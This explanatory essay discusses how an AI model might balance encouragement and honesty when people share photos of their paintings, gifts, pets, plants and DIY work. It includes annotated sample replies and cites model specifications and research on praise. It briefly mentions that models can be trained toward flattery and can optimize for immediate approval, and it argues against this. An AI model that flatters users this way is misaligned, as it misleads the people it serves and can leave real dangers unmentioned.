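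That default carries over the main idea of the older rule against sycophancy. The sentences about white lies and the sounding board may not survive word for word, so they are best treated as the 2025 wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He objects that OpenAI cut kindness and the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he does not regard as matters of style. He also quotes new text in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and says it should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences". This would apply to a painter who is about to pay for a hundred prints of a portrait with uneven eyes.

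These documents describe how models are meant to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training can still push a model towards flattery.

### Encouragement, candour or the user's choice

The argument for putting encouragement first is that a beginner's first painting matters much less than whether they paint a second, and a correct critique does no good if it makes them quit. A verdict from a photo is also uncertain, and it would be a shame to discourage someone over an apparent fault caused by the camera angle. People who share something they made may not want an assessment at all, and may only want to share the pleasure of finishing it, as they might when showing a friend a jumper they knitted.

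But encouragement has to be true and specific to work, since praise did little for performance in Kluger and DeNisi's review. The argument also holds only if the person can try again and waiting does no harm, and neither is true when a plant's roots are rotting.

One argument for putting candour first is that praise is useful only if it depends on the work. Suppose half of the paintings that people send to an assistant are good enough for a local exhibition. If the assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the others, a painting it praises has only a 51% chance of being good enough. If it praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others, that chance is 80%. The second approach disappoints more people, but painters can learn more from it. Another argument is that the owner asked a question, and withholding the answer means deciding for them what they can bear.

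An assistant can mention a fault early or late, gently or harshly, and its praise will be equally informative as long as it mentions the fault, so the argument for candour doesn't require bluntness. The argument is also weaker for questions that have no factual answer, such as whether mustard is a nice colour.

A third view is that the assistant should let the user choose the emphasis. The beginner and the art school applicant with the same uneven portrait need different emphasis, and only they know which they are. In SPIKES, a six-step guide to giving bad news that Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000, the doctor finds out how much the patient wants to know before telling them. An assistant could similarly ask, "Would you like detailed criticism, or mainly what's working?" Under the 2025 Model Spec, a user could override the honesty rule by asking explicitly, but the model could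 not assume the user wanted to. Mowshowitz reports that users can still override rules of that rank in the new version.

If an assistant asks a nervous painter "Do you want me to be honest?", the painter will assume the news is bad. People also can't sensibly decline information when they don't know what it concerns. Someone who asks for "only nice comments, please" about a home-made cot is thinking of the paintwork, not of a gap between the bars wide enough to trap a baby's head. An assistant can reasonably let users decide how much criticism they get on taste and skill, but it should mention a serious danger whatever they chose.

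### Emphasis and falsehood

All three views let an assistant choose what to emphasise. The 2025 Model Spec does not allow it to withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", which OpenAI counts as lying by omission. An assistant can apply this by asking what the person will believe after reading the reply, and whether they would act differently if they knew what it left out.

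Whether an assistant can tactfully leave out a flaw depends on what the person asked. For example, a watercolour might have lovely colours and a badly drawn boat. If the painter asks which colours work, the assistant can discuss the colours without mentioning the boat. But if the painter asks whether to enter it in a competition, praising only the colours is misleading, even if the praise is true, because the painter will take it as a yes. Calling the boat perfect would be false in either case.

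**A child's drawing.** A mother sends a picture by her six-year-old and asks "isn't it great?" Encouragement is the better starting point. Nobody involved is judging the drawing by adult standards, and a list of faults wouldn't help the mother. The assistant can say that the girl gave every person different shoes, which is a real observation that the mother can pass on. It should not call the drawing incredible or say that the girl is gifted, since one photo can't support that and Brummelman's experiment gives some reason to think that inflated praise could backfire. If the girl herself asks why her horse looks like a dog, "horses have longer legs and a longer neck" respects her more than "it looks just like a horse!" because it answers her question.

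**A finished gift.** A man has knitted a blanket for his sister's wedding, and it is already wrapped. He sends a photo and writes "I hope she loves it". One edge is wavy. He can't fix it in time, he hasn't asked about it, and his sister probably won't care, so this comes close to the cases in which Levine found that people prefer not to hear the truth. An assistant can spare him without lying by admiring the even stitches in the centre and not mentioning the edge. If he asks whether the edge is straight, the assistant should say honestly that it waves a little and that many hand-knitted edges do.

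Some finished gifts still need a warning. If someone has knitted a cardigan for a baby and the photo shows a button hanging by a thread, the assistant should mention it, because the baby could choke on the button and the knitter can still sew it on properly or phone the parents.

A woman's 16-year-old cat is dying of kidney failure, which a vet has confirmed. She sends a photo and asks, "She looks better today, doesn't she?" A photo can't show whether the cat's kidneys are working better, so an assistant shouldn't just say yes, even if that sounds kindest. If the cat is sitting up with her eyes open, the assistant can say so, add that this could be a good day and not a recovery, and ask whether the cat is eating and drinking. Asking matters because false hope can harm the cat as well as the owner. If the woman believes the cat is recovering, she may put off calling a vet about treatable pain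 or nausea.

The user should have more say over how much of the prognosis to hear. Some owners want to know how long their pet has left and others want to get through today, so the assistant can offer to talk about what to expect and wait for an answer. If the owner of a cat with kidney disease later asks whether she could have caught it sooner, telling her that nothing could have been done would be a lie unless the vet had said so. The assistant can truthfully tell her that cats often show few signs of kidney disease until it is advanced.

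### A reply about an inherited plant

Suppose someone sends a photo of a jade plant lying beside its pot, with the message "This was my dad's. He had it for thirty years. The trunk went soft this week and the roots came apart in my hands. Can I save it?" The full reply is in the left column.

| Reply | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| I'm sorry. Thirty years is a long time to keep a plant going, and I can see why you want to save it. | **Kindness.** It responds to what the owner wrote and promises nothing. |
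| The roots have rotted. They look brown and collapsed in your photo, and healthy ones wouldn't come apart in your hands. | **Finding**, with the evidence from both the photo and the message. |
| I'm confident about the roots but less sure about the trunk. The soft part probably won't recover, and I can't see how far up the rot has spread. | **Confidence**, stated separately for each part, with the reason for the doubt. |
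| You may well lose the old plant. But the top branches look plump and firm, so there's a good chance you can grow new plants from them. They would be genetically the same plant your dad grew. | **Finding and kindness.** The bad news comes first, and the comfort is a fact. |
| Today, cut off three or four firm branches with a clean knife. The cut should be pale all the way across. If you see brown, cut higher up. | **Next step**, with a test that settles the doubt about how far the rot has spread. |
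| Leave the cuttings in a dry, shaded place for about a week so that the ends harden. Then plant them in gritty cactus compost and water very lightly until they root. | **Next step.** It also prevents the likeliest cause of the rot from recurring, without blaming the owner. |

A reply that is clear about the root rot is kinder to the owner than a softer one such as "it's struggling, but try watering less and it should bounce back." The softer reply would comfort the owner for a few days, but in that time the rot could reach and destroy the branches, the only part the owner could still save.

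The reply leaves out that overwatering usually causes this kind of rot. The owner hasn't asked about the cause and doesn't need to know it to act, because the instructions for the cuttings already cover watering. If the owner asks "did I kill it?", the assistant should say that the usual cause is soil that stays wet, and that roots can rot for weeks before anything shows above the soil.

### A reply about an unsafe shelf

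A father sends a photo of a full bookshelf above his son's bed and writes, "First thing I've ever built! What do you think?" In the photo, one bracket leans away from the wall, and the plaster around its top screw has cracked.

| Reply | What the passage does |
|---|---|
| Please take the books off now, and don't let your son sleep there until the shelf is down. | **Next step.** It comes first in case the father stops reading. |
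| The left bracket is coming away from the wall. There's a gap behind it, and the plaster has cracked around the top screw. | **Finding**, in terms the father can check by looking up. |
| I can't tell what the screws are fixed into. They may be holding only in the plasterboard. Whatever the reason, a loaded bracket that has started to pull out could give way at any time. | **Confidence.** It is unsure of the cause and sure of the danger. |
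| The shelf itself is good work, especially for a first build. The corner joints are tight and you've rounded off the front edge. You can use it again. | **Kindness**, limited to what the photo shows. |
| Before you put it back up, use a detector to find the wooden studs in the wall and check for pipes and cables. Screw both brackets firmly into the studs. If there's no stud where you need one, or you aren't sure what the wall is made of, ask a carpenter which fixings will take the weight. | **Next step**, with a point at which to get help. |
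| I'd also choose a different wall. Even a solid shelf can drop a book on someone asleep. | **Next step.** The reply ends on the danger and not on the praise. |

The father asked for an opinion of his work, not a safety check, so a reply that answered only his question would start by praising the joints. He might then enjoy the compliment and leave the rest until later. Legg and Sweeny found that people who heard the bad news first were less inclined to change anything, which is a reason to mention the danger again at the end.

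The reply should still include the praise. It answers his question and shows that the fault is in how the shelf is attached, not in the shelf itself, which helps him decide what to rebuild. Most people would read "It looks great, though you might want to check the brackets at some point" as approval with a minor suggestion, even though it contains the same two facts.

The assistant might be wrong about the bracket, because a shadow can look like a gap in a photo. But moving some books for nothing would be a minor inconvenience for the father compared with a full shelf falling on a sleeping child. As with the mole, the warning is worth giving even when the chance of harm is low.
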